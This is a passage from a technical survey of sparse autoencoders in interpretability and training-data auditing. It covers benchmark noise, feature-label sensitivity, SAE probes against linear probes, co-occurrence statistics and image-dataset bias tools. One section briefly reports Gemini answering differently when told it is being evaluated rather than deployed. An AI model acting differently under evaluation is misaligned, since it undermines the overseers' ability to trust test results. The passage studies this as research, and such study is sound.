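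When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly k active features for each input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. TopK found 43% of them and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common, even though the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. This matters for audits because a rare association in a dataset is likely to involve rare features.

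The researchers then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained three constrained versions. The first has a frozen decoder, so its features' directions stay random. The second has a frozen encoder, so random weights determine which inputs activate each feature, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

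| BatchTopK SAE with about 160 active features | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept. Guessing would give 0.50. In the editing test, a researcher swaps feature values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The team also had a language model label 200 features from each SAE and tested the labels on new text. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

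Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did best on all of them. In their own statistics, which cover three layers in two models, the trained SAE does better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this SAE can still learn a great deal. For probing, the frozen encoder is the fairer control, because the probe uses the encoder's output.

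Even so, a frozen encoder raises the score from 0.50 to 0.64, and full training adds only another 0.08. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who reports that an SAE contains a feature for nursing should therefore check how closely the best feature in a random dictionary of the same size matches nursing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and say that there would be better evidence for an SAE that clearly beat these baselines.

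### How reliable are the scores?

Most of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures. He first ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so that any spread in the scores was noise. He then calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that a researcher should trust, which is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores.

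| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the version with 5 datasets and found a gap of 0.029 between their trained SAE and their frozen decoder. Chanin's threshold applies only roughly here, because it comes from a different SAE on the same layer of the same model, but a gap of that size in a single run could easily be noise. A benchmark this noisy also can't show that two SAEs are equally good.

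Spurious correlation removal, the measure of most interest to a bias auditor, did badly. A researcher trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all the doctors are men, then ablates the features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Better SAEs should score higher, but with 500 features ablated, the scores fell as training went on. With the usual 10 features, they fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that scores with many features ablated were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Scores for targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether ablating one class's features leaves the probes for other classes intact, also got worse during training. Chanin advises against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

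The other measures can separate very different SAEs but often fail to separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance. Four of those seven scores measure reconstruction. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable of the measures meant to capture more than reconstruction.

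Scores for feature labels have a further source of noise, which is the procedure for making and checking the labels. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. In the most common check, which they call detection, a language model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

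ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature measures how much its score changes when only the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between features are small compared with the variation caused by the procedure. Detection scores stayed stable when the labels were reworded, with an ICC of 0.82 in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B. When different example passages were drawn from the same corpus, the ICC was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B.

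This instability is easy to miss because the average over all features barely changes. Across four corpora, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. An auditor who picks the features with the best-scoring labels is therefore relying on the least stable part of the score. Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the variation between random draws.

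A good label is also weak evidence that a feature changes a model's behaviour. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to push the output toward a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and compared their label scores with how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, meaning that in about 65% of pairs the SAE with better labels also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. When the team used only the features with the largest effect on the next token, the correlation fell to about zero.

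### When a good label misses most cases

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature even if most texts that fit the label don't activate the feature. Precision is the share of activating texts that fit the label. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of texts that fit the label that also activate the feature.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 biographies are about nurses, and a feature labelled "nursing" is active on 22 biographies, 20 of which are about nurses.

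precision = 20 / 22 = 91%

recall = 20 / 100 = 20%

Someone who reads the 22 biographies will find the label convincing, and the usual automatic check will support it. The check uses a language model to sort a mix of activating and random non-activating texts, in equal numbers, by the label. The label is right for 91% of the activating texts. Of the 978 non-activating texts, it is wrong for the 80 about nurses and right for the other 898, or 92%. The overall accuracy is about 91%, although the feature misses four nurses in five. The missed cases barely affect the score because they are rare among the non-activating texts, and for a rarer concept they would be even harder to notice.

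The damage to an audit depends on which cases the feature misses. If all 20 nurses it finds are women, an auditor might conclude that the dataset contains no male nurses, when there may be a dozen.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it, asked for 10 new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They didn't show the model a label, so a badly worded label can't explain a low score. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had excellent labels by the usual check. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. The new passages appear to have been fair tests, since human judges called 79% of those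 that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had poor sensitivity. But the researchers had already excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the text, which removed 79% of all features in SAEs of this size. The test also stays close to the original passages, so a feature can pass it and still miss much of what its label covers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified English text about living rooms almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When they translated the test examples into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't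 respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all.

One known cause is absorption. A "maths" feature may be inactive on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active there, and training an SAE favors using one feature instead of two. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified another cause in TopK SAEs. The researchers paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active. Rare features in GPT-2 stayed active at a rate of 0.645 when k was 32 but only 0.497 when k was 128, even though reconstruction improved. A larger k includes features that barely rank in the top k, and a small change in wording can push them out. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

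Tian and colleagues had found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect when they held k fixed, but their largest dictionary had about 12,000 features, so the results may not conflict. A new training objective that keeps features above the cutoff across paraphrases raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

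### SAEs against simple probes

SAEs could still be useful despite these faults, and since 2025 much of the debate about them has been over whether they do anything that simpler methods can't. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on detection, using 113 classification datasets that ranged from front-page headlines to logical entailment. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained two kinds of probe on the activations at the last token. Ordinary probes used the raw activations. SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, in the hope that a few meaningful features would generalise better than thousands of raw activations.

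They imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measuring it on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, SAE probes were picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them didn't help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression beat SAE probes when some labels were wrong, and usually when the test texts differed from the training texts.

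The results depended heavily on the strength of the comparison method. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then let the ordinary probe use the whole text as well, through a learned weighting of the tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team recall that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared in this way.

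Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probes on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap. Citing these results and other failures, the team moved its effort away from basic SAE research, but it did not call SAEs useless.

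In the discussion that followed, the researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test what SAEs are meant to do. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not give better classifiers when they are restricted to a few of those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. The objection applies to the experiments with a handful of features, but not to all of the DeepMind results. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, with no restriction on the number of features, and it too did significantly worse on new prompts. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent that a complete decomposition would have kept.

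The other reply is that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody would have collected examples of "I hope it is correct" before noticing that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase. Smith and colleagues largely accept this and see promise in using SAEs to explore mysterious failures. Their own SAE probes quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and they then removed those differences.

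The evidence for using SAEs for discovery is weaker than the evidence against using them for detection. It consists mostly of individual successes, some of which simpler methods have matched. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded mostly to punctuation. But the classifier needed labeled data, so the result doesn't apply to searches that start without labels. Marks notes that plain semantic search of the training data was also a good alternative to SAEs in an audit of a model with a planted flaw.

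An ordinary linear probe is the better default for a concept that someone can name and label. For unknown concepts, it matters more how an interpretability method compares with other ways of searching at the same cost, such as clustering the texts or having a language model read a sample.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding the unexpected. He sees more value in controlling a known concept when nobody has data that isolates it, for example by removing gender from an occupation classifier trained on biographies of only male professors and female nurses. An SAE can help because a person can read the feature labels and choose which features to delete. However, he concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which weakens the best-known demonstration of this approach.

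## How can a model reveal associations in a dataset?

An auditor who suspects a link between "he" and "surgeon" can count how often the two words appear together in a set of biographies. Finding a link that nobody suspects is harder. An SAE can help because its dictionary already lists many concepts. The auditor runs the documents through a reader model, records which features are active in each one, and looks for features, or pairs of features, that appear unusually often.

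### From documents to labels

Jiang and colleagues describe each document by the highest value that each of their SAE's 65,536 features reaches at any token. A five-word biography might give these values:

| Feature (invented values) | She | repairs | hearts | in | Leeds | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female person | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Surgery | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
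| Legal disputes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biography gets the labels "female person" and "surgery" because those features are active somewhere in it. A corpus of 1,000 documents becomes a table with 1,000 rows and 65,536 columns of yes-or-no entries. The rest of the work is mostly counting. Later searches can reuse the table, so the reader model needs to process each document only once.

Taking the maximum preserves a feature that is active on only one sentence of a long document, whereas an average over all the tokens would almost erase it. But one stray activation then counts as much as a theme that runs through the whole text, and long documents have more room for stray activations. Suppose two unrelated features each fire by mistake on one token in 10,000. Each then labels about 18% of documents with 2,000 tokens, but only 1% of documents with 100 tokens. In a corpus with equal numbers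 of both lengths, the two features appear together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, only because both are more likely to fire in long documents.

The labels can describe how a text is written as well as what it is about. Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE method with ordinary text embeddings, which turn a document into a list of unlabelled numbers, by searching for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embeddings returned a text about a model malfunctioning in that way, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating the same French words. This helps with auditing training data because an unwanted pattern may be in the phrasing rather than the topic. The labels still have the faults described in the previous section, so a feature can miss most of the documents that fit its label.

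### Comparing two datasets

Dataset diffing means looking for properties that are more common in one dataset than in another. For each feature, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each dataset in which the feature is active, then subtract one share from the other. If an "apology" feature is active in 300 of 1,000 responses from one model and 120 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 18 percentage points. When there are several comparison datasets, they subtract the highest share among them from the target dataset's share, so the difference is positive only if the feature is more common in the target than in every other dataset. The same subtraction works on the chosen and rejected responses in preference pairs.

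The largest differences are only hypotheses. The researchers relabel the top 200 features using examples from the data, and a language model condenses them into at most 10 descriptions. Another model then reads every document and judges whether each description fits. This last step partly protects the results from bad labels, because the final percentages come from the judge, not the features.

The researchers tested the method on known differences, such as the genre of film descriptions or the tone of a chatbot's answers. GPT-5 rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. Giving GPT-5 both datasets and asking for the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so an SAE seems unnecessary for finding a single obvious difference.

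When the researchers compared one model's answers with those of nine others, the SAE's hypotheses held up more often than those of two language-model baselines, which listed differences prompt by prompt and then summarised or clustered them. The SAE's top result for Grok-4 was that the model ended its answers with an offer of further help 46.3 percentage points more often than the next model, but the clustering baseline found nearly the same habit, with a difference of 46.1 points. When only two sets of answers were compared, the SAE's hypotheses covered about as many of the distinctive responses as the baselines' did, or slightly fewer.

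The clearer advantage is cost, which Jiang and colleagues measured in tokens processed:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its base | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Two system prompts, each against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

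The SAE used about 2 to 8 times fewer tokens, and saved the most when it could reuse the same table. These figures don't translate directly into money, because token prices differ between models. They also leave out the compute needed to train the SAE, so the saving applies only when a suitable SAE already exists.

The meaning of a difference depends on the dataset chosen for comparison. In the last row of the table, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and compared its coding answers with answers given without this message. The evaluated answers contained a structured, step-by-step analysis 22.3 percentage points more often. When the researchers instead told the model that it was deployed in production, it also broke problems into explicit steps more often, by 18.2 points. Much of the change may therefore come from having any such message. Comparing the two messages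 directly would better test whether the model behaves differently when it is being evaluated.

### Searching for pairs of concepts

Diffing needs a second dataset. To find associations within one dataset, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that tend to be active in the same documents. They measure this with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of documents with each concept and P(A,B) is the share with both, then

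NPMI(A,B) = ln[P(A,B) / (P(A) × P(B))] / −ln P(A,B)

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the actual overlap divided by the overlap expected if the concepts were unrelated. Dividing the logarithm by −ln P(A,B) gives a score from −1 to 1, where −1 means the concepts never appear together, 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they always appear together.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents contain concept A, 25 contain B and 15 contain both. If A and B were unrelated, the expected share with both would be 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, or half a document. The actual share is 0.015, which is 30 times as high, so

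NPMI = ln 30 / −ln 0.015 = 3.40 / 4.20 ≈ 0.81

NPMI is the same in both directions, so it can hide differences that matter to a bias auditor. Here 75% of documents with A also contain B, but 60% of documents with B contain A. If A were "offensive" and B a religion, these percentages would mean quite different things. The researchers considered using the larger percentage instead, but it ignores how common each concept is. If B appeared in 900 of the 1,000 documents, about 90% of documents with A would contain it by chance.

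Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, because a text about dogs is also likely to be about pets, and an SAE may have several features for the same concept. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only the high-NPMI pairs whose labels are unrelated in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. They also use a language model to drop features that only concern grammar or formatting, and can remove pairs whose features mostly fire on the same or neighbouring tokens.

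Discarding pairs with similar labels could remove the stereotypes that an auditor is looking for. An embedding model also learns from human text, so it might place "nurse" close to "woman" because the two often occur together in its training data. The filter would then discard that pair along with the obvious ones. An auditor concerned with particular social groups should probably examine pairs involving those groups without this filter.

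### Planted texts and real comments

To test whether the search can find rare associations, the researchers planted 10 artificial texts among 990 from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. The planted texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The SAE search found pairs related to all three combinations. The researchers used keywords to judge whether a pair was related, so a pair labelled "Russian" and "emoji" would count as a match for the Croatian texts.

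The baseline was a language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to 10 correlations. When the researchers shuffled the texts, it found the planted correlations in some runs and missed them in others, even though it was set to always pick its most likely next token. An auditor would want the same answer whatever the order of the texts. In a larger test with ten batches of 1,000 texts, 1% of them planted, the baseline found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

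This is good evidence that counting is more reliable than asking a model to notice patterns in a very long prompt, but weaker evidence that counting would help an auditor find the association sooner. The baseline succeeded only if its list of 10 included the planted pair, while the SAE search succeeded if a related pair appeared anywhere among its candidates, which a person still had to look through.

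In 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, the search found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. A language model judge read a sample of the comments and confirmed most of these broader associations. The baseline's suggestions were more mixed. For example, it linked criticism of media bias with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the judge found no comment in its sample that contained both. In the Pile, the SAE search linked question-and-answer formats with software, and biographies with category labels. These links reflect two of the Pile's main sources, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

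Such co-occurrences don't show what a model trained on the data would learn. An offensive comment that mentions a religion might be an attack on its members or an angry reply to such an attack, and both are counted the same way. What a model learns also depends on its training objective. A toxicity classifier could use mentions of a religion as a clue to toxicity, or ignore them because insults are a better clue. A language model trained on the same comments has to predict every word, so it might learn to produce insults after mentions of a religion even without toxicity labels.

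Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase "I hope it is correct" from its training data. In 10,000 of its SFT examples, their search linked features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts with a feature for hope in the responses, which the language-model baseline missed. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties, along with others they had noticed, and gave them to the trained model. Prompts with several parts and a character in a story triggered the phrase most. These included some coding problems, where the original association with maths couldn't explain it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a comparison model, never used the phrase. The associations in the dataset helped the researchers choose which prompts to try, but they needed the experiment to find out whether Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and how widely it would use it.

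### Chance among two billion pairs

An SAE with 65,536 features has 65,536 × 65,535 / 2 pairs, or about 2.1 billion. In a search of this size, even very unlikely coincidences will happen often. In the earlier example, 20 documents contained A and 25 contained B. If all 2.1 billion pairs had these frequencies and none of the concepts were related, chance would still produce these overlaps:

| Documents with both | NPMI | Chance of at least this overlap | Expected number of pairs |
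|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 1 in 13,000 | about 166,000 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 in 500 billion | 0.004 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 1 in 10²² | practically none |

An overlap of 5 documents means little when it turns up in a search across pairs, though it would look impressive if the auditor had asked about that pair in advance. An overlap of 15 is far too large to be a coincidence.

Rare features can have a high NPMI by chance. If two features each appear in only one document, and it is the same document, their NPMI is exactly 1. Among 5,000 features that each appear in one of 1,000 documents, about 12,500 pairs would get this score by chance. A search therefore needs a minimum frequency as well as a minimum NPMI. Jiang and colleagues required features to be active in more than 1% of documents when they searched for links between prompts and the answers of successive OpenAI models.

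The simplest correction for multiple tests, known as Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 2.1 billion pairs, the threshold becomes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the overlaps of 10 and 15 pass and the overlap of 5 fails. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, which may be stricter than an auditor needs for a list of leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the pairs reported. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and accepts every pair up to the largest k for which

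p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the share of false discoveries the auditor will tolerate. If q is 0.1 and the procedure accepts 10,000 pairs, the threshold works out at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 20,000 times more lenient than Bonferroni's, although the guarantee requires that the tests be independent or depend on each other only in certain ways.

Held-out data lets the auditor test far fewer pairs. The auditor searches one part of the corpus, shortlists perhaps 200 pairs, and tests only those on documents that were not used in the search. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. An overlap of 5 in 1,000 held-out documents would now pass, because its probability by chance is about 0.00008. The auditor has to fix the features, labels and cutoffs before looking at the held-out part. Copies of the same document must also stay on the same side of the split, or the same coincidence will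 appear in both parts and look like a real association.

A split-half check runs the whole search separately on two random halves of the dataset and compares the lists. It shows how stable the findings are, including their ranking. A single search tends to make the ranking look more reliable than it is, because the top pairs rank highly partly by chance. The check works less well for rare associations, because one half may contain too few examples. If only 10 documents contain a pair, one of the halves will get two or fewer of them about one time in nine.

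Another approach is to repeat the search on shuffled data, where any associations are due to chance. The auditor shuffles each feature's yes-or-no values among the documents, which keeps the feature's frequency but breaks its links with other features. If the real corpus gives 400 pairs above the cutoff and shuffled versions give 40 on average, roughly a tenth of the 400 are probably coincidences. Shuffling only among documents of similar length or from the same source also accounts for co-occurrence caused by length or source. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* applied a permutation test, based on the same idea, to trained models. A fairness gap of 0.256 between the genders in one model was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), while a gap of 0.055 in another could easily have been (p = 0.57).

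Requiring several methods to agree also reduces false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in the representations of medical images, compared 12 detection methods on artificial data. When there was no shortcut, three of the methods reported one, but requiring at least 7 of the 12 to agree gave no false positives. However, this rule missed a shortcut that was real but weak, because only 5 methods detected it.

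None of these corrections helps if the documents aren't independent. When 15 documents come from the same web template, their overlap is one coincidence, not 15. Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs with randomly chosen ones and had a language model judge whether the concepts were present. But the judge read a sample of the same comments the search had used, so its verdict shows that the labels fit, not that the associations would recur in other comments.

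How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor who uses 5,000 documents to make a claim about a whole corpus needs to guard against patterns that arose by chance. The same is true for claims about why the data has a pattern, for example that the people who wrote the comments were prejudiced. But if the 5,000 documents are the entire training set, the model could learn a pattern in them even if it is a coincidence.

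### Concepts the reader model lacks

These tests all check for false discoveries, and no equally simple test exists for missed associations. A reader model can't reveal a concept it doesn't represent, and an SAE can't reveal one its dictionary lacks. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire, trained on chatbot conversations. Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features", which the researchers suggest may be why they found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features.

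This gap matters when auditing training data, because harmful content is one of the main things auditors look for. The search in CivilComments shows that features for offensive language remained, but it doesn't show how many kinds of harm had lost their features. If a search for instructions for making weapons finds nothing, for example, the auditor can't tell from this alone whether the dataset contains any. One way to check is to write a few documents that contain the concept, add them to the corpus, and see whether any feature responds to them.

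A larger reader model may not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They tested how well feature labels written from a few examples predicted the features' activity on other examples. The larger model did better on chatbot responses, which resemble the text its SAE was trained on, but about the same on biology abstracts and the Pile.

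### Sea turtles on the beach

The same approach works for images if the reader is a vision model. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) audit image datasets with class labels, such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so a classifier might learn to recognise sand rather than turtles. Their reader is CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lies close to its description. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations for each image patch and average each feature's activation over the patches.

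ConceptScope sorts the features for each class into three groups. Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, make the object recognisable. Context concepts are everything else that appears with the object, and bias concepts are the context concepts that appear unusually strongly. For text, Jiang and colleagues had to compare labels to remove obvious pairs. Choi and Lim can use the images themselves, because they can see from patch activations where a concept is and cover that region.

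Let P(y|x) be the similarity that CLIP computes between image x and the name of class y. For concept c, the method averages two ratios over the images of the class:

necessity N = P(y|x) / P(y|x with c covered)

sufficiency S = P(y|x with everything except c covered) / P(y|x)

The alignment score is A = (N + S) / 2. A concept counts as a target if its score is at least a chosen number of standard deviations above the class's mean score.

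In an example with invented numbers, a turtle photograph has a similarity of 0.30. The similarity falls to 0.20 with the shell covered and to 0.27 with only the shell visible, so N is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, S is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and their average, A, is 1.2. For the beach, the similarity is 0.29 with it covered and 0.15 with only it visible, so A is about 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.95, the shell is a target concept and the beach is context. The second step compares the average activations of the class's context concepts. If their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.3, a context concept counts as a bias concept when its average activation is more than one standard deviation above the mean, or above 0.5, as a beach at 0.9 would be.

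This makes the search automatic, but the definition of bias has some odd consequences. The cutoff compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class. If nearly every photograph in a dataset had a blurred background, that feature could count as a bias of every class, even though it wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart. Averaging over patches also favours concepts that fill the picture, like a beach, over small objects. The method also uses CLIP to determine which concepts belong to a class such as turtles. If CLIP has learned to associate turtles with beaches strongly enough, the beach could be classed as a target concept rather than a bias. Choi and Lim acknowledge the more general limit that their concepts depend on what CLIP represents.

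ConceptScope was tested on datasets with known biases, such as Waterbirds, in which the background is correlated with the kind of bird. For each group of test images, it had to retrieve 10 images that contained the misleading attribute. It got all of them right on Waterbirds, as did two of the three older methods. On the harder NICO++ dataset, 73–74% of its images were correct, against 60–67% for the best alternative. The older methods need to train a classifier and study its mistakes, whereas ConceptScope analyzes the training set directly, so it can find a bias even when the test set has no images that would expose it.

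The researchers also report that the SAE recognises labelled attributes better than image captions do, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72, against 0.58 for the better captioning model. This comparison gives the SAE an advantage, because the researchers used labelled training images to choose the best feature and threshold for each attribute but did not tune the captions in this way.

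In datasets without known biases, ConceptScope found associations between mannequins and necklaces, bridegrooms and East Asian settings, and ice rinks and New York City. To connect such findings to model behaviour, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by how strongly the target and bias concepts were present. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lower when the target was strong but the bias concept was weak. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on context but doesn't prove it, since photographs without the usual background may be harder for other reasons, such as an odd angle or poor light.

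### Audits that start from recorded metadata

Some datasets record attributes of each item, which an auditor can test directly. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, a framework for doing this with any type of medical data. It ranks attributes by how much they reveal about the correct label (utility) and how well they can be recovered from the input (detectability), since an attribute needs both to become a shortcut.

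Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 400 of the 500 from one and 100 of the 500 from the other. A classifier could be right 80% of the time using only the hospital, so the attribute has high utility. If the scanners leave visible marks, it is also easy to detect, and the hospital goes to the top of the list. The patient's insurance type might predict pneumonia just as well, but a classifier given only the X-ray can't use it unless something in the image reveals it. The position of a text label on the image might be easy to detect but unrelated to the disease.

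Like the SAE searches, G-AUDIT produces hypotheses about bias, not proof that a model has learned it. Detectability is stronger evidence than co-occurrence because it rules out clues that aren't in the input. G-AUDIT also depends much less on feature labels and corrections for multiple tests. With 12 recorded attributes, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.004, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for all pairs of SAE features. But G-AUDIT can only test recorded attributes. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler next to suspicious moles and nobody recorded it, G-AUDIT would miss the ruler, while an SAE might have a feature for it.

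## Can the effects of training data be predicted before training?

Preference pairs allow more specific predictions of what a model will learn than a search for associations does. Because DPO favours the chosen responses, a concept that appears more often in them than in the rejected ones should become more common in the model's answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure and compared the procedure's predictions with the results of training runs.

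Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs from the research institute Ai2, which used it to train its Olmo 3 models. Most of the experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on a companion set of example responses. Before DPO, the researchers ran each prompt and both of its responses through this model and recorded which SAE features were active, so the reader model was also the model they were about to train.

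The paper is by staff at Goodfire, the company whose SAE Jiang and colleagues used. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into a product, Silico. It invites developers to sign up for early access to Silico in its announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

A single SAE feature is often too narrow to describe a habit such as refusing or flattering, so Bhalla and colleagues first group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 feature groups. They then score every preference pair on every group:

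u = (features present only in the chosen response − features present only in the rejected response) / (features in the group)

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. Suppose a group of 10 features covers cautious medical language. In one pair, 4 of them are present only in the chosen response, 1 is present only in the rejected response, and the other 5 are in both or neither. The score is (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3.

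Next, the researchers sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which feature groups are active in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. If they sorted the pairs by their chosen-minus-rejected scores, they would be certain to find differences in those scores between topics. For each topic and feature group, they then calculate

Δ = (average u inside the topic) − (average u outside it)

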